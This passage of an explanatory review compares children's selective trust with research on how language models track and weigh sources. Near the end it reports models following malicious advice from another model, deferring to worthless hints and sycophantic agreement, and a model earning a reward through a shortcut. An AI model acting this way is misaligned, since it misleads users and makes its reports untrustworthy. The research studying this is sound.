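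The reversed order also doesn't rule out that children go by a general good or bad impression of a person. A child may come to dislike a woman who calls a baby a car, and that dislike could spread to the object she pointed to earlier. Other experiments make this less likely to be the full explanation. Schütte and colleagues cite one in which children preferred a strong person for tasks that needed strength and a knowledgeable person for tasks that needed knowledge, provided they had correctly identified who was which. *Selective Trust in Preschoolers* describes a similar result with one person who knew the names of toys and another who could work them. Children who went only by a general impression would have chosen the same person for everything.

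Wrong words might also make children wary of a speaker who hasn't claimed anything false. In *Questions can answer questions about mechanisms of selective word learning*, Luchkina, Morgan and colleagues (2018) had informants only ask questions about familiar objects, using either the right name or a wrong one. Someone who asks whether a ball is a shoe hasn't shown that she knows less than someone who asks whether it is a ball. The 128 three- and four-year-olds remembered new words from both kinds of informant, but responded more slowly after the wrong names. Wrong names may therefore make a child hesitate without making her reject what the speaker teaches her.

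If children judge what a speaker knows, they should excuse mistakes that have a good explanation. According to Nurmsoo and colleagues, whether they do depends on the task. In one experiment, a blindfolded speaker misnamed objects and then took the blindfold off. Three- and four-year-olds still distrusted her, although they could say that the blindfold had caused her mistakes. They treated her like an inaccurate clock, which people learn to ignore without asking why it is wrong.

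Children were more forgiving in the tunnel game that Robinson and Whitcombe used, where a speaker might have to say what colour a toy is after only feeling it. They were more willing to believe her later if she had made mistakes because she had the wrong kind of information than if she had looked at the toy and still got its colour wrong. Nurmsoo and colleagues suggest that children may be stricter about words because a wrong word will mislead them for years, whereas what was in a tunnel hardly matters later. Children may also find it easier to keep track of one speaker than of two. Either way, preschoolers can reason about what a speaker knows, but they don't always do so when deciding whether to believe her.

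### Knowing the answer oneself

When a speaker contradicts a child, either of them may be wrong. The more likely the child is to be right, the more the contradiction should lower her trust in the speaker.

Suppose an object has two possible names, and a child's own choice has a probability *p* of being right. She meets a speaker who is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or bad (right 10% of the time), and the speaker gives the other name. A bad speaker disagrees with her when she is right and he is wrong, or when she is wrong and he is right, which has a probability of 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*). For a good speaker, the probability is 0.1*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*). These add up to 1, and both kinds of speaker were equally likely to begin with, so the chance that this one is bad is:

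0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*

If the child is 99% likely to be right, the disagreement raises the chance that the speaker is bad from 50% to 89%. If she is 60% likely to be right, it rises only to 58%. If she is guessing, it stays at 50%, because disagreement with a guess is not evidence about the speaker.

An overconfident child will therefore unfairly distrust people who contradict her. The five-year-olds in Bradford Pillow's study were 77% certain of guesses that had a 50% chance of being right. A child who trusted that certainty would think a speaker who contradicted her was 72% likely to be a bad source. A language model that judged sources by comparing their claims with its own beliefs would have the same problem.

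Even infants rely more on advice when they can't tell what to do. Nurmsoo and colleagues describe an experiment in which 18-month-olds stood at the top of a slope while their mothers encouraged or discouraged them. The infants ignored encouragement on slopes that were clearly too steep and discouragement on slopes that were clearly easy. They followed the advice when they couldn't tell whether they would manage.

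*Knowing who knows* (Kuzyk, Grossman and Poulin-Dubois, 2020) used separate tasks to measure infants' confidence in their own knowledge and their trust in a speaker. The speaker named familiar objects correctly or incorrectly, then taught the infants a new word. Infants who lacked confidence were more inclined to accept the word from the unreliable speaker. They may have doubted their own knowledge too much to distrust her for her mistakes.

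Baer and colleagues describe this result differently. They say the infants who learned from the unreliable speaker were those who judged their confidence poorly, because these infants kept trying at tasks they couldn't do. But low confidence is different from poor monitoring. An infant who doubts herself when she is likely to be wrong is monitoring well, while one who keeps trying at an impossible task may be overconfident or just stubborn. It is therefore hard to tell from this experiment whether low confidence or poor monitoring makes an infant easier to mislead.

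The link between children's metacognition and whom they choose to learn from is mostly absent in preschoolers. Diane Poulin-Dubois and her colleagues found no relation in two experiments, reported in *Do I know what they know?* (2023). Baer and colleagues had also found essentially none in 374 older children.

Understanding other people's minds may matter more. In Poulin-Dubois and colleagues' study, children who reasoned better about beliefs were more selective in the second experiment and in the combined sample, though not in the first. *Theory of mind selectively predicts preschoolers' knowledge-based selective word learning* (Brosseau-Liard, Penney and Poulin-Dubois, 2015) found that this ability predicted whether children chose the more accurate speaker, but not whether they chose the stronger person to lift a box. But Pasquini and colleagues found no link after controlling for age,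 and children who failed every question about false beliefs still preferred a speaker who was always right. Understanding false beliefs may therefore be helpful but not necessary for choosing whom to trust.

A child's confidence may still affect whom she trusts, despite the lack of a link between trust and self-monitoring. In the usual two-informant task, speakers name things like balls and spoons, which nearly every preschooler knows. A child who judges her own knowledge badly will still know what a ball is, so she will notice when a speaker misnames it as easily as any other child. Differences in monitoring should matter most when a child half knows the answer, and the task is designed to avoid such cases. Researchers could instead use words that a child has only recently learned, ask how sure she is of each one, and then have a speaker contradict her. If confidence guides trust, the contradiction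 should lower her trust in the speaker mainly when she was sure of the word.

Trust can also override what a child probably knows. In some of Pasquini and colleagues' films, both women gave a wrong name for a familiar object, such as a ball or a shoe. Most children gave the right name, but 11 across the two experiments accepted one of the wrong names. Nearly all of those 11 agreed with the woman who had been right about the other objects.

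## Can a model learn where a claim came from and how far to trust its source?

A model can learn to name the document an answer came from and to favour a source with a good record, but ordinary training doesn't require either. Models can often estimate roughly how reliable a source is, but this has little effect on which claims they accept unless something makes them consider it.

### What pre-training leaves out

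People take account of where they read something, but in pre-training a model gets the same kind of correction for a word in an encyclopedia as for a word on a joke page. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Apple's Tim Cook, who appears in biographies but also in memes ("Tim doesn't cook anymore").

Recognising what kind of text it is processing helps the model predict what comes next, because a forum post full of insults is likely to continue differently from a medical leaflet. But the model only needs to recognise the style while the text is in view. People sometimes ask a child, "Who told you that?", but the model is not later asked which document a fact came from.

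A model may still retain some trace of a fact's history. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity encodes how recently it trained on something. This is a clue to when the model learned a fact, but not from whom. Similarly, the faintness of a memory can help a child tell which of two facts she has known longer.

### Training a model to name its source

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave every document a label and trained a model to produce the label along with its answer. They generated 100,000 short documents about invented people, each mixing facts from two to four biographies. Each label combined the first three letters of the surnames in the document, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained a small model, TinyLlama, on all the labelled documents, then trained it to answer questions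 and cite labels for half of them and tested it on the other half.

When the label followed every sentence, the model answered 89% of the test questions correctly and cited the right document for 47% of those correct answers. When the label appeared only once, at the beginning or end of the document, the model cited poorly. Khalifa and colleagues think a label at the end becomes attached to the document as a whole, while a question concerns one fact in it. The model could cite a document labelled only at the end if it first recited the rest of that document.

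The model also needed to train on each document with its sentences in several orders. Repeating the facts in other documents made its answers more accurate but didn't help it cite their sources.

The labels contained parts of surnames, so the model might have guessed them from the question, but two results suggest it didn't. When two questions were about different people with the same surname, the model's ten best guesses for one hardly overlapped with those for the other. And when the labels were random eight-digit numbers, the model still cited the right document 40% of the time.

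Real documents are harder. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents, with titles as labels. It compared adding titles to the text with a more active method, in which another model wrote practice questions. Some questions named a document and asked about its contents. Others asked for an answer and the titles of the documents supporting it. The table shows the percentage of citations that were correct for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights.

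| Training | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Fictional documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation practice only, without training on the documents | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Title at the end of each passage | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Title after each fact | 20.5 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Practice questions in both directions | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |

Repeating the label had worked on the invented biographies but helped little here. The practice questions helped much more, although they added about seven times as much text as the original documents contained. Wikipedia is a poor test because an article's title usually names its subject, so a model can often guess the title.

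More repetition made the model better at recognising a document but no better at citing it. On the fictional documents, its accuracy at naming a document from the full text rose from 27% to 75%, but its accuracy at naming the source of its own answers fell from 8% to 6%. With the practice questions, it reached 95% at naming documents and 54% at naming the sources of its answers. Children also seem to gain more from practice at working out a source than from being reminded of it.

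A correct citation shows only that the document supports the answer. If 20 web pages contain the same fact, the model may cite one but have learned the fact from another. Source monitoring would require the model to identify the page it learned from. Khalifa and colleagues' test comes closer to this, because each fact appeared in only one document, apart from the reordered copies.

### Attaching web addresses

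Developers can also put the source in front of the text. Gao and colleagues added the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, to each document for the first 90% of pre-training. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion word fragments averaged 56.7% on ten tests, the same as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion fragments.

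The algorithm didn't score the model's predictions of the address, so the model learned what to expect from a site but got no practice at naming the site behind a claim.

Giving the finished model a web address can change its answers. On one set of common-sense questions, it got 55% right with no address, 61% with the address of a trivia site and 54% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The model could be judging each site's quality, but it may just be imitating the site, which it could do without distrusting what an unreliable site says.

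Later studies disagree somewhat about which labels help. Gao and colleagues reported benefits from model-generated topics and from web addresses replaced with meaningless codes, which suggests that labels work mainly by grouping related documents. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that addresses sped up learning but topic labels and scores for educational quality did not. According to *Beyond URLs* (2025), other labels can also help if they are detailed enough.

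The quality score had no effect on how fast the model learned, which is disappointing because it comes closest to indicating how far to trust a document. But a model could come to rely more on the better documents while learning at the same speed, and measuring speed would not show this.

Labels can also have drawbacks. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments with artificial languages, that models trained with labels became worse at inferring the hidden context of a short unlabeled passage. A model that is always told the source may get less practice at working it out.

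### Telling its own words from a user's

A chatbot also has to keep track of sources within a conversation. If it guesses a date and later treats the date as something the user supplied, it has mistaken its own guess for a fact. Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for the ability to distinguish what one imagined from what one perceived.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a human test of this ability for six models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. On half the trials, the model received a pair of words and copied the second. On the other half, it received one word and made up the second. It then judged whether it had been given the second word or had made it up, and rated its confidence.

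When the models judged the source of each word immediately, all of them correctly identified every word they had made up. Some did much worse on words they had been given, mostly because they had copied them wrongly. A model that replaces a given word with its own is arguably right to claim it, so many of these errors are weak evidence about source monitoring.

The researchers then had each model work through 10 or 20 pairs before asking about any of them. Without feedback, the models answered "external" for 76% of the words they had received, but also for 62% of their own words. Most could barely tell the two apart. The exception was Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, whose discrimination score after ten pairs was equivalent to about 84% correct with no bias towards either answer. People taking similar tests also tend to mistake words they imagined for words they saw.

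Telling the models whether their answers were right had mixed effects. With ten pairs, Llama 3.3 became slightly better at identifying sources, but the AUROC of its confidence ratings was 0.34, which means it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. The smallest Gemma model began to reverse its answers, labeling its own words as external and the given words as its own. This feedback appeared as text in the conversation and didn't change the models' weights, so we can't infer from these results what the same feedback would do as a training signal.

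The failures are odd because the transcript marks each turn as the user's or the model's, so a model could in principle look up who supplied a word. But Ranjan and colleagues left the maximum text length at the software's default, so some early pairs may have been missing from the model's input in the longer conversations.

For the same reason, a model's success at identifying sources within a conversation shows little about whether it can do so for knowledge stored in its weights. A person who finds the source of a quotation by searching her notes hasn't shown that she could remember it without them. The model has no transcript to search for a fact it learned in pre-training, so it can name the source only if training connected the fact to it.

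### Learning more from a reliable source

Even if a model can't name a source, it might learn more from that source than from another. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested this with a task much like the two-informant task for children.

The researchers took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced many of their names with random strings. Some training examples defined a string, for instance "xyz" as Cleopatra. Others were questions and answers about it, such as what xyz did ("Queen"). Each definition began with one of two random tags, which stood for the two speakers. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers to the questions, and definitions with the other never did. About 1,000 people appeared with each tag.

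The model then trained on new definitions, some with the reliable tag and some with the other tag, without any questions. All of these definitions were correct, so only the tag gave the model a reason to treat them differently. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new people better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The effect was small but held up over 20 runs with different random tags, and it was larger in bigger models.

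*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the model infers a source's reliability from how well its claims fit the rest of the training data. If so, ordinary pre-training could teach a model something about which sources to trust, as long as the text shows who is speaking. For example, an encyclopedia's claims about Cleopatra will help predict far more of the other documents than a hoax will.

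When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly which name a string stood for, however, it did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. They can't explain this. On that test, the model seems to have learned to discount the unreliable source more clearly than to trust the reliable one.

### Estimates that models don't use

Real sources don't come with tags that are always right or always wrong. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with the names of 132 news sites. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973, then told it that one of the sites had given a particular figure and asked again. The figure was either correct or a half, a third, double or triple the correct one. The sites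 varied in popularity and in reliability, which the researchers took from a score combining several published ratings.

A sensible model should change its answer more in response to a reliable site than an unreliable one. But the size of the change barely correlated with the site's reliability (0.03), and only slightly more with its popularity (0.07).

The correlations could be low just because the questions use different units, which could hide the effect of the source. An answer about population can change by millions, while a percentage can't change by more than 100. But Ashkinaze and colleagues also compared trials with the same question and the same distortion. The models changed their answer more for the more reliable site in 51% or 52% of these comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

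The models could rate the sites better than this suggests. When the researchers asked them to rate a site before answering, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published scores. The changes in their answers then correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings and 0.09 with the published scores. The problem is therefore partly that the models rated the sites poorly and partly that they didn't fully apply their ratings. The 0.46 may also overstate how much they applied them. The models probably rated each site with its claim already in front of them, so an absurd figure in the claim could have lowered both the rating and how much the models changed their answers.

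Newer and larger models were better at telling good claims from bad ones but no better at judging sources. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers when shown a false claim and GPT-3.5 kept 58%, but both scored about 0.03 on source reliability. A model with more knowledge can check more claims, but that doesn't help with questions outside its knowledge, where the source matters most. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so current models may do better.

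Some newer models have a related problem with bad advice. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, 24 tasks such as avoiding scam listings or choosing a safe repair for faulty code. On average, the models solved about 71% of the tasks without advice, 91% when another model gave helpful advice and 31% when its advice was malicious. But when asked how valuable each suggested action was, the models generally rated good suggestions above bad ones.

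Some of this may be a failure of control, like that of the three-year-olds who could tell which woman was more accurate but didn't prefer her new words. The models may also have evaluated the advice only when asked to rate it, so we can't assume they had judged it bad and followed it anyway.

Models can also give weight to sources that deserve none. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)." Three small reasoning models moved towards the suggested answer. A professor's hint had more effect than a friend's, which had almost the same effect as a dog's.

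The researchers also told two of the models how accurate the source was. Suppose a source picks the right one of four options with probability *r*, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. Its choice should multiply the odds on that option by:

*r* / ((1 − *r*) / 3) = 3*r* / (1 − *r*)

A hint from a source that is right 70% of the time should multiply the odds of the hinted option by 7, which would raise an even chance to about 88%. If the source is right 25% of the time, the hint should change nothing, and if it is never right, the hint should rule the option out. Yet both models moved substantially towards the hinted option when the stated accuracy was 25%, and even when it was zero. They did move away from an option when the hint was an explicit statement that the option was wrong.

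Training could produce this behaviour. When Guo and colleagues rewarded a small artificial model equally for following hints from an informative source and an uninformative one, it learned to follow both, although it followed the informative source more. They couldn't check whether the three reasoning models had received similar rewards. But if people reward a chatbot for agreeing with them whether or not they are right, we should expect similar behaviour.

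### Learning from a record of past answers

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, tried to train models to judge a source by its past answers, as children do. Each model received two peers' responses to five earlier questions, then their responses to a new one. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. As the researchers defined it, the record of earlier questions didn't show which responses were correct, so the model had to judge that for itself.

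Training models with a reward for the right final answer made them more accurate. To check whether they were using the peers' records, the researchers swapped the peers in the test, so that the one who had always been right was now wrong. A model that relied on the records should then get nearly everything wrong. In another test, both peers were wrong. The table shows the percentage of right answers for a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights.

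| | Usual test | Peers swapped | Both peers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, answers only | 73% | 62% | 5% |
| Coding, answers only | 76% | 68% | 12% |
| Mathematics, answers with reasoning | 87% | 81% | 49% |
| Coding, answers with reasoning | 87% | 89% | 32% |

Swapping the peers made little difference, so the model had made little use of their records. It relied heavily on their current answers, since its accuracy fell sharply when both were wrong. It had apparently learned to pick the more plausible of the two answers. This usually worked, so the reward didn't particularly encourage any other strategy.

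Zhou and colleagues then split the task in two. The model first saw only the record, described each peer and named the more reliable one, earning a reward if it chose correctly. It then answered the new question using its description instead of the record. With answers only, its accuracy rose from 73% to 81% in mathematics and from 76% to 89% in coding. The mathematics figures seem to come from 37 questions, so the gain there is about three more correct answers.

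The separation was necessary because when the model saw everything at once, adding a reward for naming the reliable peer lowered its accuracy to 62% in mathematics and 55% in coding. The researchers found that it was using the current answers to guess which peer was reliable. This is a common problem with rewards, since a model can earn them through a shortcut that doesn't require the intended skill.

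With the two-part method, swapping the peers did cause a large drop, more than 40% for Gemini 3 Flash, which is good evidence that the model used the record. The drop also shows the risk of relying on the record, because a peer with a perfect history can still be wrong or start to deceive.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) used less extreme records, closer to the pairs of mostly right and mostly wrong speakers that four-year-olds can partly tell apart. Six models read about a fictional village where two men, Oren and Teo, forecast whether the river would be high or low. A log listed each man's forecasts for 20 weeks beside the actual river level. One man was right in 18 of the 20 weeks and the other in 10.

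The models then rated how likely various claims were to be true, from 0 to 100. Some claims were new forecasts, and others explained events in the village by a natural cause, such as goat pens spreading a fever, or by a spirit. The table shows how much higher the models rated a claim when the better forecaster made it.

| Model | New forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
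| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

If high and low water are equally likely, a forecast should score about 90 if it comes from a man who is right 90% of the time, and about 50 if it comes from one who is right half the time. The ideal difference for new forecasts is therefore around 40 points. Qwen and Sonnet came close to this, while GPT-5 and Llama used less than half of the available information. All six models nearly always chose to consult the better forecaster.

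The models did much better here than with news sites, but the task was easier. The log included every outcome, so the models only had to compare and count. Children in the two-informant task have to spot the mistakes themselves and remember who made them.

Five of the models used the forecaster's record to judge claims about natural causes, but hardly used it for claims about spiritual ones. The models gave almost no credence to spiritual claims that nobody endorsed, so perhaps no speaker could have made a difference. Guan therefore had the models answer as lifelong residents of a village where spirits exist, which made the spiritual claims more believable. Four of the five models still relied on the record more for natural causes than for spiritual ones, but in Qwen the difference disappeared. The results show where the models draw a boundary, but we can't tell whether it is in the right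 place, because nobody can say exactly how far skill at forecasting rivers should count towards explaining fevers.

Every model also gave the forecaster's record less weight for natural causes when he said his forecasts came from a river spirit instead of a measuring post, although the log was identical. Preschoolers also sometimes consider how a speaker got his information.

Guan also compared speakers identified by their role, with no track record. In an earlier study across 24 countries, people had found vague New Age statements more credible from a scientist than from a spiritual leader. The models mostly preferred the spiritual leader, but usually switched to the scientist when the same empty sentences used words such as "entropy." Guan tested only two statements of each kind, but the models' preferences seem to have depended partly on whether the vocabulary suited the speaker, which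 is a poor guide to the speaker's knowledge.

### Which signals would be needed?

To learn what children learn about sources, a model would need to see claims paired with their sources, practise recalling those sources, and get evidence of which sources turn out to be right. It would also need an incentive to use what it learned. Researchers have tried each of these separately.

| What the learner needs | What researchers have tried | Result |
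|---|---|---|
| To see who is making a claim | Web addresses in pre-training | Faster learning, and answers that change with the address |
| To practise recalling the source | Questions that require a citation | Correct citations about a quarter to a third of the time on real documents |
| To find out which sources are right | Random tags on true and false definitions | A small preference for learning from the reliable tag |
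| To gain by judging the source well | A reward for naming the reliable peer | Better answers, if the model judges the record separately |

The citation practice is the closest thing to a training counterpart for source monitoring, since it scores the model for naming a source and improves that ability on new questions. The reward for naming a reliable peer is the closest thing to a counterpart for selective trust. But that model judged peers whose responses were in the prompt, not sources in its pre-training data, and the experiment doesn't show that it would distrust a claim already stored in its weights.

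Combining these signals would allow a harder test, modelled on an experiment by Dautriche and colleagues in which toddlers became less committed to a woman's words once she proved unreliable. Researchers could train a model on claims from two labelled websites, then on evidence that one site is often wrong. If the model had connected the claims with their sources, it should become less confident in that site's earlier claims and stay about as confident in the other site's. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main experiment instead gave the evidence about each source before the new claims.
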